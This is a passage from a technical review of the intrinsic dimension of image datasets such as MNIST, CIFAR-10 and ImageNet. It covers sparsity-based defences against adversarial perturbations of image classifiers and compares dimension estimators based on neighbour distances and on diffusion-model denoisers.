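Near any one such image, the collection has only 154 dimensions, because a small enough change cannot bring a nonzero coefficient to zero, so an equally sparse image nearby must have its nonzero coefficients in the same positions. This is far above the 26 to 35 dimensions estimated from neighbour distances for CIFAR-10. Both figures could be right, because real images need not fill the subspaces and could lie on a 26-dimensional surface that passes through them. The 154 dimensions would also be hard to detect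 from neighbour distances, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and there are so many subspaces that an image's nearest neighbours would usually lie in different ones.

The huge number of subspaces need not make learning much harder, because many learning guarantees depend only on the logarithm of the number of alternatives. The natural logarithm of 10^264 is about 608, or roughly four for each nonzero coefficient. For sparse linear models, the number of examples needed therefore grows as s·log(d/s) instead of d. Those results assume a known basis. A learner that also has to find the dictionary has many more unknowns, so the bound of Sulam and colleagues grows with d times the number of atoms.

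### Removing most of an attack

An attack that shifts every pixel up or down by ε has energy dε². An orthonormal transform preserves this energy and, if the attack looks like noise, spreads it about evenly over all d coefficients. The image's energy is concentrated in a few large ones. A *sparsifying front end*, which keeps the s largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero before classification, then retains most of the image but only a fraction s/d of the attack's energy. Keeping 5% of the coefficients would shrink the ℓ2 norm of a CIFAR-10 attack of 8/255 per pixel from 1.7 to about 0.4.

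An attacker who knows about the front end will concentrate the attack on the coefficients that the front end is most likely to keep, which include those of large blocks. Lightening one half of a 16 × 16 block by ε and darkening the other half by ε changes the block's Haar coefficient by 16ε, whereas random changes of the same size change it by only about ε.

Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) analysed attackers who ignore the front end and attackers who know it in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*. Their classifier takes a weighted sum of an image's d pixels. Without the front end, an attacker can move the sum by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about εdμ if the average absolute weight is μ. If the attacker knows the weights but ignores the front end, the attack's component along any direction of unit length, multiplied by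 the weights' component, averages εμ. The s directions that the front end keeps therefore contribute about εsμ, which is s/d of the damage without it. If the attacker also knows the front end, the damage is at most of order s times a power of log d, so most of the reduction remains in large images.

These results need several assumptions:

- Each image has exactly s nonzero coefficients in a fixed orthonormal basis.
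- The classifier's weights are independent random numbers with a mean and median of zero.
- The attack does not change which coefficients are the s largest. This is certain if the smallest of them exceeds 2Mε, where M is the largest sum of absolute values in any basis pattern.
- For the informed attacker, the sum of absolute values in each basis pattern that the front end keeps grows no faster than log d.

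Random weights favour the front end, because training gives a classifier larger weights in directions where images differ, and the front end tends to keep those directions. The condition on the basis patterns is also hard to satisfy for photographs. A Haar pattern that covers w pixels has an absolute sum of √w, so the sums for the largest blocks grow as √d, and the patterns for those blocks carry much of a photograph's energy.

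Marzi and colleagues tested the defence on telling 3s from 7s in MNIST, using a smoother wavelet than Haar's and a linear classifier retrained on the sparse images. The attacker could change each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The table compares accuracy without a front end and with one that keeps 2% of the coefficients.

| Attack | No front end | 2% kept |
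|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| Takes the front end into account | 0% | 94.62% |

So about 16 coefficients are enough to distinguish these two digits, and discarding the others made the classifier slightly more accurate. The 94.62% is best read as an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the attacker computed the changes in one step and assumed that the front end would keep the same coefficients. A stronger attack could try to change which ones it keeps. Marzi and colleagues mention that repeated attack steps do more damage when the front end keeps many coefficients, but they did not pursue this because such a front end removes too little of the attack.

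*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) extends the argument to neural networks. Many networks consist of linear maps and switches that replace negative values with zero. If a small attack flips few of the switches, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier near the image, and the front end weakens the attack much as it would for a linear classifier. The experiments again used MNIST, whose flat black backgrounds make it especially favourable to sparsity.

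### A guarantee for learned dictionaries

Sulam and colleagues prove a guarantee that requires neither exact sparsity nor random weights. Their encoder solves the sparse coding problem above, and the guarantee depends on the encoder gap τ, the margin by which all but s atoms stay out of an image's code. If an attack's ℓ2 norm ν is below τ/2, the same atoms stay out of the altered image's code, and the code changes by at most ν/√(1−η). Here η measures how much the dictionary distorts the lengths of combinations of s atoms, and is 0 for an orthonormal basis.

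A bound on the movement of the code also bounds the change in the classifier's scores. Let ρ be the lead of the winning class over the runner-up and c the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The label cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min(τ/2, ρ√(1−η)/c).

An attacker can therefore succeed either by bringing new atoms into the representation or by overcoming the classifier's margin with the existing ones. Computing η is generally intractable, so Sulam and colleagues replace it with an upper bound based on the inner products between atoms.

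They evaluated this guarantee on 200 MNIST test images with a dictionary of 256 atoms. They measured *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the formula rules out every attack of a given size. The results were similar to those of randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Smoothing works with any classifier, but it needs heavy computation and its guarantee holds only with high probability. The sparse coding guarantee holds with certainty and takes little computation.

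The guarantee rules out only fairly small attacks. The gap τ can never exceed λ, so no certified radius can exceed λ/2. This limit is 0.1 and 0.15 for the two models that Sulam and colleagues trained, and the theory assumes images with a length of at most 1. Raising λ raises the limit but makes the code cruder and the classifier less accurate.

Sulam and colleagues gave no certified accuracies for CIFAR-10. They also warn that the conditions on coherence may become prohibitive for dictionaries that repeat each atom at every position, the kind that suits photographs best. The simplest bound on η, (s − 1) times the coherence, must be below 1, but for the ImageNet dictionary of Zarka and colleagues, s times the coherence is about 60. This bound therefore cannot be used to certify that dictionary. The dictionary may still be stable, since the bound is crude and the encoding converged well in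 practice.

### Tests on photographs

Photographs are only approximately sparse, which weakens the argument for a front end more than the small size of the discarded coefficients suggests. If the squared error falls as 1/s, the m-th largest coefficient is roughly proportional to 1/m. The 154th and 155th then differ by less than 1%, so a tiny change to the photograph can swap which one is kept. In an exactly sparse image, the 155th would be zero, and only a large attack could move it into the kept set. One swap of small coefficients does little harm, but an attacker can make many at once, and the proof by Marzi and colleagues then no longer applies.

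Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure*, tested how much protection sparse coding gives on CIFAR-10. They replaced every convolution in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, with sparse coding. The resulting network withstood random noise better than the ordinary one, and with λ tuned to the noise, it still classified 33% of the images correctly at the strongest noise level. Its accuracy was 0.13% under an iterative attack of 8/255 per pixel that took the sparse coding into account. The argument for a front end assumes that a perturbation is spread over all directions, which is true of random noise but not necessarily of an attack.

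Hou and colleagues blame the squared error in the sparse coding problem, which gives large deviations too much influence on the code. They add a penalty on the absolute error, which grows more slowly. The explanation is not fully convincing for this attack, which changes no pixel by more than 8/255, though the deviations may become larger in deeper layers. They report that the added penalty improves robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained these networks adversarially, so the improvement adds to that standard defence and does not show that sparsity can replace it.

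A classifier can also use sparse features, whether or not the images themselves are sparse. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares two ways of reducing an image to a short list of numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses weighted sums of all the pixels, chosen to preserve as much variance as possible. Sparse PCA restricts each sum to a few pixels. On MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a small network lost accuracy more slowly under attack with sparse PCA than with ordinary PCA.

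Using fewer pixels limits the effect of per-pixel attacks. If the squared weights in a sum add up to 1, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε can move the sum by at most ε√m, where m is the number of pixels in the sum. This limit is 28ε for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image and about 7ε for 50 pixels. Steunou and colleagues claim a similar benefit for ℓ2 attacks, but it does not follow from their definitions. Ordinary PCA uses perpendicular directions of length 1, so it never lengthens a perturbation. No other set of directions of length 1 has a better worst case, so sparse PCA can at best match it.

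The remaining objection is that a front end discards detail the network may need. *Trans-defense* (2025) reports that attacks mostly change the fine-scale wavelet coefficients and leave the coarse ones relatively intact. Dropping the fine scales altogether would remove most of those changes, but it would also lower accuracy on unaltered images, because the networks' predictions depend on those coefficients. Keeping the largest coefficients at any scale does less damage because it preserves sharp edges. The loss of detail even helped for MNIST digits and the ImageNet scattering code, though it may do more harm for photographs. Steunou and colleagues start from the view that networks owe part of their ordinary accuracy to faint patterns that predict the label but that an attacker can easily overwrite. If that is right, a front end that removes those patterns makes a network more robust but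 less accurate on unaltered images, however sparse the images are.

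## The case against a single low dimension

The neighbour-distance estimates for MNIST imply that about 14 numbers are enough to describe a digit locally. Estimates from networks that remove noise from images are five to eleven times higher for MNIST, and they vary from digit to digit. For photographs, these estimates vary so much with the image and the amount of noise that some researchers doubt that a photograph dataset has a single intrinsic dimension.

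### What a denoiser knows about the surface

A *diffusion model* is a network that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. It can also generate images, by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Suppose the noise has variance σ² at each pixel. The best guess at the clean image behind a noisy image y is the average x̂(y) of all clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. A classical identity links this guess to the density p of noisy images:

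(x̂(y) − y)/σ² = ∇ log p(y).

The right-hand side is the *score*, a vector in pixel space that points in the direction in which log p rises fastest. A trained denoiser therefore gives an estimate of the score at any noisy image.

The score near a low-dimensional surface points almost straight back to it. For example, data might lie on a horizontal line in the plane, spread along it with standard deviation 1, with noise of σ = 0.01 added in both directions. At a noisy point 1 unit from the centre along the line and 0.01 above it, the horizontal part of the score is about −1 and the vertical part is −0.01/0.01² = −100, so the score is within one degree of vertical. With less noise, the vertical part grows but the horizontal part doesn't, because it only reflects how the data thin out along the line.

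Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, prove this for curved surfaces of any dimension. They assume the data lie exactly on a smooth surface of finite extent, with a smooth density that is never zero there. For any point close enough to the surface, the angle between the score and the direction to the nearest surface point then shrinks to zero as the noise does.

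Scores collected around one image thus fill the directions that lead off the surface and leave the directions along it nearly empty. Around a point on a coiled wire, for instance, they fill the plane that cuts across the wire, so two of the three dimensions are full and one is empty. The number of empty directions is the intrinsic dimension k. Stanczuk and colleagues count them in four steps:

1. Choose an image and make 4d copies of it, each with a different sample of slight noise. For MNIST this means 3,136 copies.
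2. Compute the score of each copy with the trained network.
3. Put the 4d score vectors side by side in a matrix and compute its d singular values, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of d perpendicular directions.
4. Sort the singular values from large to small, find the largest drop, and count the values after it. That count is the estimate of k.

The count can differ between images, so they repeat the procedure at many images and report the largest result. They argue that errors nearly always lower the count. If the noise is too strong or the network is imperfect, the scores have false components along the surface, in directions where they should have none. They consider too high a count very unlikely, because it would require the scores to have no component at all in some direction off the surface.

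### Tests on data of known dimension

Stanczuk and colleagues tested the method on artificial data before applying it to MNIST. They placed spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space. They also made two sets of 32 × 32 images, one with squares of varying brightness and one with blurred spots of varying width, all at fixed positions. The true dimension of each image set is the number of squares or spots. The table compares their method with the MLE and with local PCA, which counts the main directions of variation among neighbouring images.

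| Data | True k | Scores | MLE, 20 neighbours | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 11 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Sphere | 50 | 51 | 34.0 | 51 |
| 100 squares | 100 | 100 | 34.4 | 78 |
| 100 spots | 100 | 98 | 35.3 | 18 |
| MNIST | unknown | 152 | 13.3 | 38 |

A 10-dimensional sphere lies in a flat space of 11 dimensions, and a 50-dimensional one in a flat space of 51. The estimates for the spheres match the dimensions of these flat spaces, so the sphere test alone can't show that the method handles curvature. A harder test used a one-dimensional curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, with coordinates sin t, sin 2t, ..., sin 100t. The scores gave the correct value of 1, while local PCA gave 32.

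The method also worked on two spheres of different dimension in the same space. It gave 10 for a point on the 10-dimensional sphere and 31 for a point on the 30-dimensional one. It also worked with a moderately inaccurate network. When Stanczuk and colleagues added random errors to the scores on a 25-dimensional sphere, the drop stayed in the right place as long as the errors were less than half the length of the scores. When they clustered the points of a 10-dimensional sphere very tightly, the estimate fell to 7, but the MLE fell further, to about 4.

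Later tests were much less favourable. In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) ran the method on mixtures of several surfaces and found that, with the original settings, it gave almost the full ambient dimension every time. For a mixture of surfaces of dimension 10, 30 and 90 in a 100-dimensional space, the average error was 62. These experiments used a slightly different kind of diffusion model, and choosing the noise level automatically gave much better results, but the experiments still contradict the claim that large overestimates are very unlikely. This failure probably doesn't explain the MNIST estimate of 152, which is far below the ambient dimension of 784.

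### Digits and clothing

Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) repeated the measurement in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, a study of which surfaces make networks hard to train. They trained their own diffusion models and counted the empty directions among the scores in much the same way. The table shows both sets of MNIST estimates.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
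|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 113 | 66 | 131 | 120 | 107 | 129 | 126 | 100 | 148 | 152 | 119 |
| 2024 | 102 | 66 | 120 | 109 | 73 | 101 | 109 | 72 | 114 | 104 | 97 |

Both studies put the digit 1 lowest, at 66, and the digits 4 and 7 next. They disagree about the 9, which has the highest value in the first study and one near the middle in the second. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute its value of 152 to the shape's greater geometric complexity, but an estimate that drops by a third with a newly trained network is weak support for that explanation. The two studies also use the same method, so their agreement shows that the numbers can be reproduced but is little evidence that they are right.

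Stanczuk and colleagues examined 500 images of each digit, and the table gives the largest estimate for each, though many images gave lower ones. Taking the maximum makes sense if every 9 has the same true dimension and the lower estimates are errors. But if some 9s can vary in more ways than others, the maximum describes the most complicated 9 in the sample instead of a typical one.

For independent evidence, Stanczuk and colleagues trained *autoencoders* on MNIST. An autoencoder consists of one network that compresses an image to a fixed number of values and another that reconstructs the image from them. They trained autoencoders with different numbers of values. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 13 and 38, the dimensions estimated by the MLE and local PCA respectively, and began to level off at around 152. They conclude that the MLE underestimates the dimension and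 advise caution about the values that Pope and colleagues obtained with it for standard datasets.

The autoencoder test is evidence for a dimension well above 14, but it isn't conclusive, because an autoencoder can need more values than the surface has dimensions. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but no continuous code with a single number can distinguish all its points, so an autoencoder needs two. In principle, twice the dimension is always enough for a smooth surface, so a 14-dimensional surface would need at most 28 values. Continued improvement up to 150 values is hard to reconcile with that limit, unless training fails to find such a short code because the surface is strongly curved.

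Kiani and colleagues obtained even higher values for two other datasets in MNIST's format. Across the ten classes, the values range from 128 to 205 for KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters, and from 125 to 596 for FMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The highest is about three quarters of the 784 pixels, which is hardly low-dimensional. Kiani and colleagues take the variation between classes as evidence that real image data do not satisfy a single bound on dimension. However, they found limited support for the manifold hypothesis when they shrank the images, because for some datasets the number of pixels fell faster than the estimated dimension.

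### Dimension from the spread of probability

Kamkari and colleagues developed another estimator, FLIPD, which needs no matrix of scores. It rests on how quickly added noise dilutes the probability at an image. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, and blur them with noise of standard deviation σ. The noise spreads the probability near an image x over a distance of about σ in each of the d − k directions off the surface, so the blurred density at x is proportional to 1/σ^(d−k). In logarithms,

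log p_σ(x) ≈ (k − d) log σ + constant.

The intrinsic dimension is d plus the slope of the line relating log density to log σ, where d is the number of pixels and σ is the scale of the added noise. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so if their intrinsic dimension were 14, halving σ would multiply the density at a digit by 2^770.

An earlier method trained a separate density model for each of several noise levels and fitted a line to their results. FLIPD gets the slope from a single diffusion model. When noise spreads a density, the density at each point changes at a rate that depends only on how the density curves there, as with heat in a metal plate. Writing this in terms of the score s gives

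k̂ = d + σ² (tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²).

The trace tr ∇s adds up how fast each component of the score changes when its own pixel changes. The formula is easy to check for a flat surface. At an image on the surface, the score has no component off the surface, and its component along the surface contributes almost nothing after multiplication by σ². After a small step off the surface, the score points back with strength 1/σ² per unit of distance. The trace is therefore about −(d−k)/σ², and the estimate is d − (d−k) = k. The formula assumes that noise is only added to the image. Many diffusion models also shrink the image as they add noise, so using the formula with them requires rescaling.

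Kamkari and colleagues proved that the slope converges to k − d when the surface is flat. They conjectured the same for curved surfaces, because any curved surface looks flat up close and weak noise makes the result depend only on the immediate surroundings of x.

In practice the noise can't be arbitrarily weak, because trained scores become unstable when it is very weak. The choice of noise level also changes the estimate. For points on the surface of a thin doughnut, FLIPD gives 2 at low noise and 1 at higher noise, where the doughnut is indistinguishable from a ring. Kamkari and colleagues plot the estimate against the noise level and look for a *knee*, a sharp bend after which the curve is nearly flat. This procedure had an average error of 1.3 on the mixture of 10-, 30- and 90-dimensional surfaces. On a mixture in 800 dimensions its average error was 14, while local PCA was almost exact.

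On images, the procedure gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for FMNIST. The MNIST value is close to the results from counting empty directions, which is some confirmation because FLIPD uses the scores differently. The FMNIST value, however, is little more than half of 299, the mean of Kiani and colleagues' ten values.

These figures come from simple networks in which every pixel connects to every unit. Such networks can't produce good colour photographs, so Kamkari and colleagues switched to U-Nets, the standard image-denoising architecture, for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. With U-Nets, the curves no longer had a usable knee, even for MNIST. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend strongly on the architecture. The dimension shouldn't, because it is a property of the data. FLIPD therefore gives no reliable absolute dimension for the photograph datasets.

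FLIPD is more useful for ranking images by complexity. With U-Nets, the rank correlation between FLIPD and the size of an image's compressed PNG file was between 0.82 and 0.88 on MNIST, FMNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For local PCA, it ranged from about zero to 0.41. Images with high estimates typically have a lot of texture and detail. FLIPD is also fast enough for large images, taking about 0.2 seconds per picture with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Just collecting the scores for the earlier method would take 2.5 hours. With Stable Diffusion, the FLIPD calculation uses the 16,384 numbers to which the model compresses a picture of 786,432 pixel values, and it assumes that the compression preserves the dimension.

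### A probability for every photograph

Guth and colleagues start from a density over all of pixel space instead of assuming that images lie on a surface. Their model is a network that takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t and returns U(y, t), the negative logarithm of the density. The same model was also used to compare wavelet sparsity with probability.

Training has two targets. The first, as in any diffusion model, is for the gradient of U with respect to the image to match the direction of the noise. This is not enough when the data form separate clusters, because the slopes within two clusters don't determine which of them is more probable. With enough noise the clusters merge, so they can be compared by following how the density changes as the noise grows. The second target therefore trains the derivative of U with respect to t. At the highest noise level, the noisy images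 are almost pure Gaussian noise, whose density is known, and this fixes the absolute value of U. On a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, the first target alone failed to recover the true density, but the two together succeeded.

No one knows the true density of photographs, so Guth and colleagues check their model in two ways. On held-out colour photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, it needs 3.36 bits per pixel value. Other recent models need between 3.0 and 3.8, but the figures are only roughly comparable because preprocessing differs. They also trained two models on separate halves of the data. When each half contained 100,000 images, the two models assigned nearly the same probability to every image. The probabilities therefore depend little on which images a model was trained on, though both models could share the same bias.

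The results on probability and dimension concern 64 × 64 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, so d = 4,096. The average of U over clean images is the entropy of the dataset, and it implies that photographs fill only about one part in 10^4,670 of the pixel space. With 256 brightness levels, that is about 10^5,180 photographs among 10^9,860 possible images. Photographs can fill this small a share of the space and still vary in all 4,096 directions.

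The most probable of the 50,000 test photographs is about 10^14,000 times as probable as the least probable. For the improbable ones to appear in the dataset at all, they must belong to a region so large that its volume almost makes up for its low density. This wide range of probabilities counts against the simplest version of the sparse view, in which the wavelet coefficients of an image are independent of each other. If they were, the logarithm of the probability would be a sum of many independent terms and would be about the same for nearly all images.

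The shape of these regions also differs. Averaging two photographs of medium or high probability usually gives an image of much lower probability, because two superimposed photographs don't look like a photograph. When Guth and colleagues averaged two densely textured images, the probability rose slightly, because the result is another texture with less contrast. The midpoint between two points on a thin curved surface normally lies off the surface, so the textured images behave more like points in a solid region.

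### A different dimension for each image and scale

To measure such differences, Guth and colleagues define the *effective dimension* of an image x at noise variance t as the average squared error of the best denoiser, divided by t:

d_eff(x, t) = E‖x − x̂(y)‖² / t.

Adding noise of variance t to each of an image's d pixels adds a total energy of about td. If the images near x form a flat k-dimensional surface, the best denoiser can remove only the part of the noise that leads off the surface, because moving x along the surface gives another plausible image. The remaining squared error is tk, and dividing it by t gives k. For example, noise with t = 0.0001 adds an energy of about 0.41 to an image of 4,096 pixels. If the denoised image still has a squared error of 0.05, the effective dimension is 500.

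The definition is closely related to FLIPD. Guth and colleagues show that the effective dimension also equals d plus the slope of the log density against log σ, with the log density averaged over noisy copies of x. FLIPD uses the slope of the log density at x itself.

The effective dimension of ImageNet depends on the image and the amount of noise. With very strong noise, it is close to zero for every photograph, because the whole dataset is small compared with the noise and looks like a single point. As the noise weakens, the effective dimension rises toward 4,096, but at very different rates for different photographs. For noise variances between 10^−9 and 10^−2, almost every dimension from the lowest to the highest occurs for some photograph. Images with a small object on a blank background keep a low effective dimension even at weak noise, while densely textured images have nearly all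 4,096 dimensions even when the noise is fairly strong.

The denoising errors that Guth and colleagues report for colour photographs with 12,288 pixel values each give a rough idea of the averages. The values below are those errors divided by the noise variance, with noise measured in steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Error as a share of noise energy | Average effective dimension |
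|---|---|---|
| 255 steps | 1.3% | 160 |
| 45 steps | 8% | 970 |
| 8 steps | 27% | 3,300 |
| 1.4 steps | 60% | 7,300 |
| 0.26 steps | 90% | 11,100 |

A common attack can change each pixel value by 8 steps. The average at 8 steps is more than seventy times the 43 dimensions that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet, even though their photographs were larger.

All these numbers rely on an imperfect denoiser, which makes larger errors on average than the best possible one. Guth and colleagues point out that the averages are therefore upper bounds. They also can't guarantee that their training method comes close to the true density.

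At very weak noise, the estimates reflect the model more than the data. The model's density is above zero everywhere by construction, so the effective dimension must reach 4,096 once the noise is weak enough, whatever the data look like. Training also included no noise with a variance below 10^−9. The rounding of pixel values is already a problem below a variance of about 10^−5, according to Guth and colleagues, or a standard deviation a little under one brightness step.

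Rounding also affects their results for colour photographs. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.045 steps, rounding each value to the nearest whole step would remove almost all of it, so the true effective dimension is close to zero. But the network leaves about 96% of the noise in place. The dimensions at such fine scales should be disregarded, but the wide spread between images at variances from 10^−5 to 10^−2 doesn't depend on them.

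Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions "remain too high to explain how the curse of dimensionality is avoided", and that photographs must have some further regularity that no one has yet described. They don't calculate how low the dimension would have to be, and a better denoiser might lower their estimates. But their conclusion doesn't really depend on the high values. Even if the neighbour-distance estimate of 43 for ImageNet is right, a 43-dimensional cube has about 9 trillion corners to measure, whereas their two models agreed after training on 100,000 images each. Low dimension alone therefore can't account for how much the models learned from so few images.

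## Why the estimates disagree

Published estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension range from 7 to 152, and those for ImageNet photographs range from 15 to several thousand. Estimators based on neighbour distances give the low values, and those based on denoising networks give the high ones. The limited number of images and the different scales at which the methods analyse them account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

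### Neighbours that are far away

Neighbour-distance estimators assume that an image's nearest neighbours are close enough for the surface the images lie on to be nearly flat, and their density nearly constant, over that distance. Suppose N images fill a k-dimensional ball of radius 1 evenly. A smaller ball of radius t at its centre contains a fraction t^k of the images. It contains one image on average when N·t^k = 1, so the nearest neighbour of the central image is about N^(−1/k) away. For N = 10,000, this distance is 0.40 in 10 dimensions, 0.87 in 64 and 0.93 in 128. In 64 dimensions, the nearest neighbour is almost as far away as the edge of the dataset. Reducing this distance to 0.40 would take more than 10^25 images.

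Wide neighbourhoods make the estimates too low. The estimators rely on the number of neighbours within a distance t growing as t^k, where k is the intrinsic dimension. But in high dimension nearly every image lies close to the edge of the dataset, so a large ball around it extends into empty space and the number of neighbours grows more slowly than t^k.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* tested the MLE and TwoNN on sets of 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the shortfall grew with the true dimension. Placing a 50-dimensional ball in a larger ambient space made little difference. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* found the same pattern on spheres. From 500 points on a 20-dimensional sphere, the MLE gave 13.5 and TwoNN gave 15.9.

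The problem is milder if the true dimensions are as low as the published neighbour-distance estimates. The formula then gives a distance of 0.46 for MNIST (60,000 images in 14 dimensions), 0.66 for CIFAR-10 (26 dimensions) and 0.72 for ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 43 dimensions). Even with these estimates, a photograph's neighbours are not very close to it.

### Generated images and added noise

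Pope and colleagues checked the MLE on BigGAN pictures of basenji dogs, including at higher dimensions. The table gives the estimates from 10,000 pictures for two values of m, the number of neighbours.

| Free numbers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.3 | 15.7 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| m = 20 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

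The estimates stop rising at about 32. One explanation is that 10,000 pictures are too few to distinguish 64 dimensions from 128. The other is that BigGAN may turn 128 free numbers into pictures that vary noticeably in only about 30 ways.

A rough calculation suggests that both explanations are needed. For 10,000 points from a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in every direction, the number of neighbours within distance t grows roughly as t^40 near the nearest neighbour when k = 64, and as t^60 when k = 128. The shortage of pictures can therefore explain most of the shortfall at 64 free numbers. But if that were the only cause, the estimate should have risen by about half at 128. It didn't rise, probably because the last 64 free numbers change the pictures very little.

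In another experiment, Pope and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 image once with random noise that had between 256 and 2,560 independent components. This raised the dataset's dimension to at least the number of components.

| Noise dimensions | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 2,048 | 2,560 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 19.7 | 30.9 | 57.1 | 77.8 | 110.0 | 136.1 |
| m = 5 | 27.6 | 42.5 | 78.3 | 110.2 | 153.4 | 196.6 |

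With 2,560 noise dimensions, the true dimension is at least 2,560, but the estimates are 136 to 197, only 5% to 8% of that minimum. Undoing an apparent double correction for bias would raise them to about 265, which is still far too low. Pope and colleagues expected to underestimate the dimension because ordinary differences between images may outweigh the noise. They attribute the shortfall mainly to having too few images.

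With 256 noise dimensions, the estimates lie between 20 and 28, compared with 13 to 21 for unaltered CIFAR-10 at the same choices of m. An estimate of 26 for CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with a true dimension in the hundreds. But the images probably do not vary strongly and about equally in hundreds of directions, because the estimator can return values well above 100 when the variation is spread that widely. The low estimates are better evidence that a few directions account for most of the difference between images than that the images vary in only a few directions.

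### Different methods on the same images

Pope and colleagues also applied three other estimators to four of the datasets. One of them, GeoMLE, computes the MLE for neighbourhoods of several sizes and uses a regression to correct for curvature and uneven density. Another, the graph-distance method, links each image to its neighbours and compares the lengths of the shortest paths through the resulting network with distances on spheres of known dimension.

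| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE, m = 5 | 11 | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| GeoMLE | 25 | 21 | 93 | 96 |
| TwoNN | 15 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Graph distance | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The highest estimate for CIFAR-10 is almost fourteen times the lowest. Tests on artificial data don't settle which is right, because a method that works on one kind of data can fail on another. GeoMLE was accurate on high-dimensional cubes, where TwoNN needed too many points and the graph method became erratic. But on basenji pictures generated by varying 10 numbers, GeoMLE and TwoNN gave estimates far above 10, and the graph method gave estimates far below it.

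Even a single estimator can give different results for the same data. TwoNN gave 11 for CIFAR-10 in this comparison, but Salvatore and colleagues obtained about 20 for single classes. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) reports 26 for both birds and cats. Differences in how outliers were handled may explain part of the disagreement. When Facco and colleagues applied TwoNN to a 20-dimensional dataset with many extreme points, they got 6 using every distance ratio and 22 after leaving out the largest tenth. Huang and colleagues also left out the largest ratios. A few extreme ratios could therefore account for the value of 11. This is a guess, and it would not explain why one group found 21 for cats and another found 26.

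The 2025 survey compared eight estimators on the artificial face pictures, which have three known degrees of freedom, and on 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1.

| Method | What it uses | Faces | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Distances to two neighbours | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| DANCo | Distances and angles | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| Wasserstein | Distances between random subsets | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| MLE | Distances to many neighbours | 4.3 | 9.0 |
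| TLE | Distances among neighbours | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| MADA | Distances to two neighbours | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| Local PCA | Main directions of variation | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| CA-PCA | Main directions, adjusted for curvature | 25.7 | 84.7 |

The DANCo values come from earlier studies that used a modified version of the method. The survey's own runs of the original version often gave estimates close to the number of pixels.

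CA-PCA was one of the best methods on the survey's artificial surfaces, but its estimate of 25.7 for the faces is clearly wrong. The survey attributes this to the thousands of pixel values in a picture, since many small variations among them can add up to directions that look significant. CA-PCA's result for the digit 1 is harder to dismiss because nobody knows the true dimension. The survey treats 8 to 11 as the expected range, but that range comes from earlier estimates, so it isn't an independent check.

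The score-based estimate for the digit 1 is 66, closer to CA-PCA's 84.7 than to the other seven values. Both methods count directions, and a weak direction can count as much as a strong one. Weak directions contribute much less than strong ones to the distance between two images. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different criteria for which directions should count, as well as from errors in finding them.

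### The scale of measurement

The dimension of a dataset depends on the scale at which it is measured, just as a thin sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across a room and three-dimensional under a microscope. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. TwoNN gave the expected value of 2 on random subsets of about 1,000 points and higher values on larger subsets.

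This happens because adding points brings neighbours closer together while the noise stays the same size. If the plane is a unit square, the nearest of 1,000 points is typically 0.016 away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0002 in each of 20 directions separates two points by about 0.0013, so it hardly matters. With all 50,000 points, the nearest neighbour along the plane is 0.0022 away, and the noise makes up a substantial part of the distance. More data therefore reduces the bias from wide neighbourhoods but makes the estimate more sensitive to noise.

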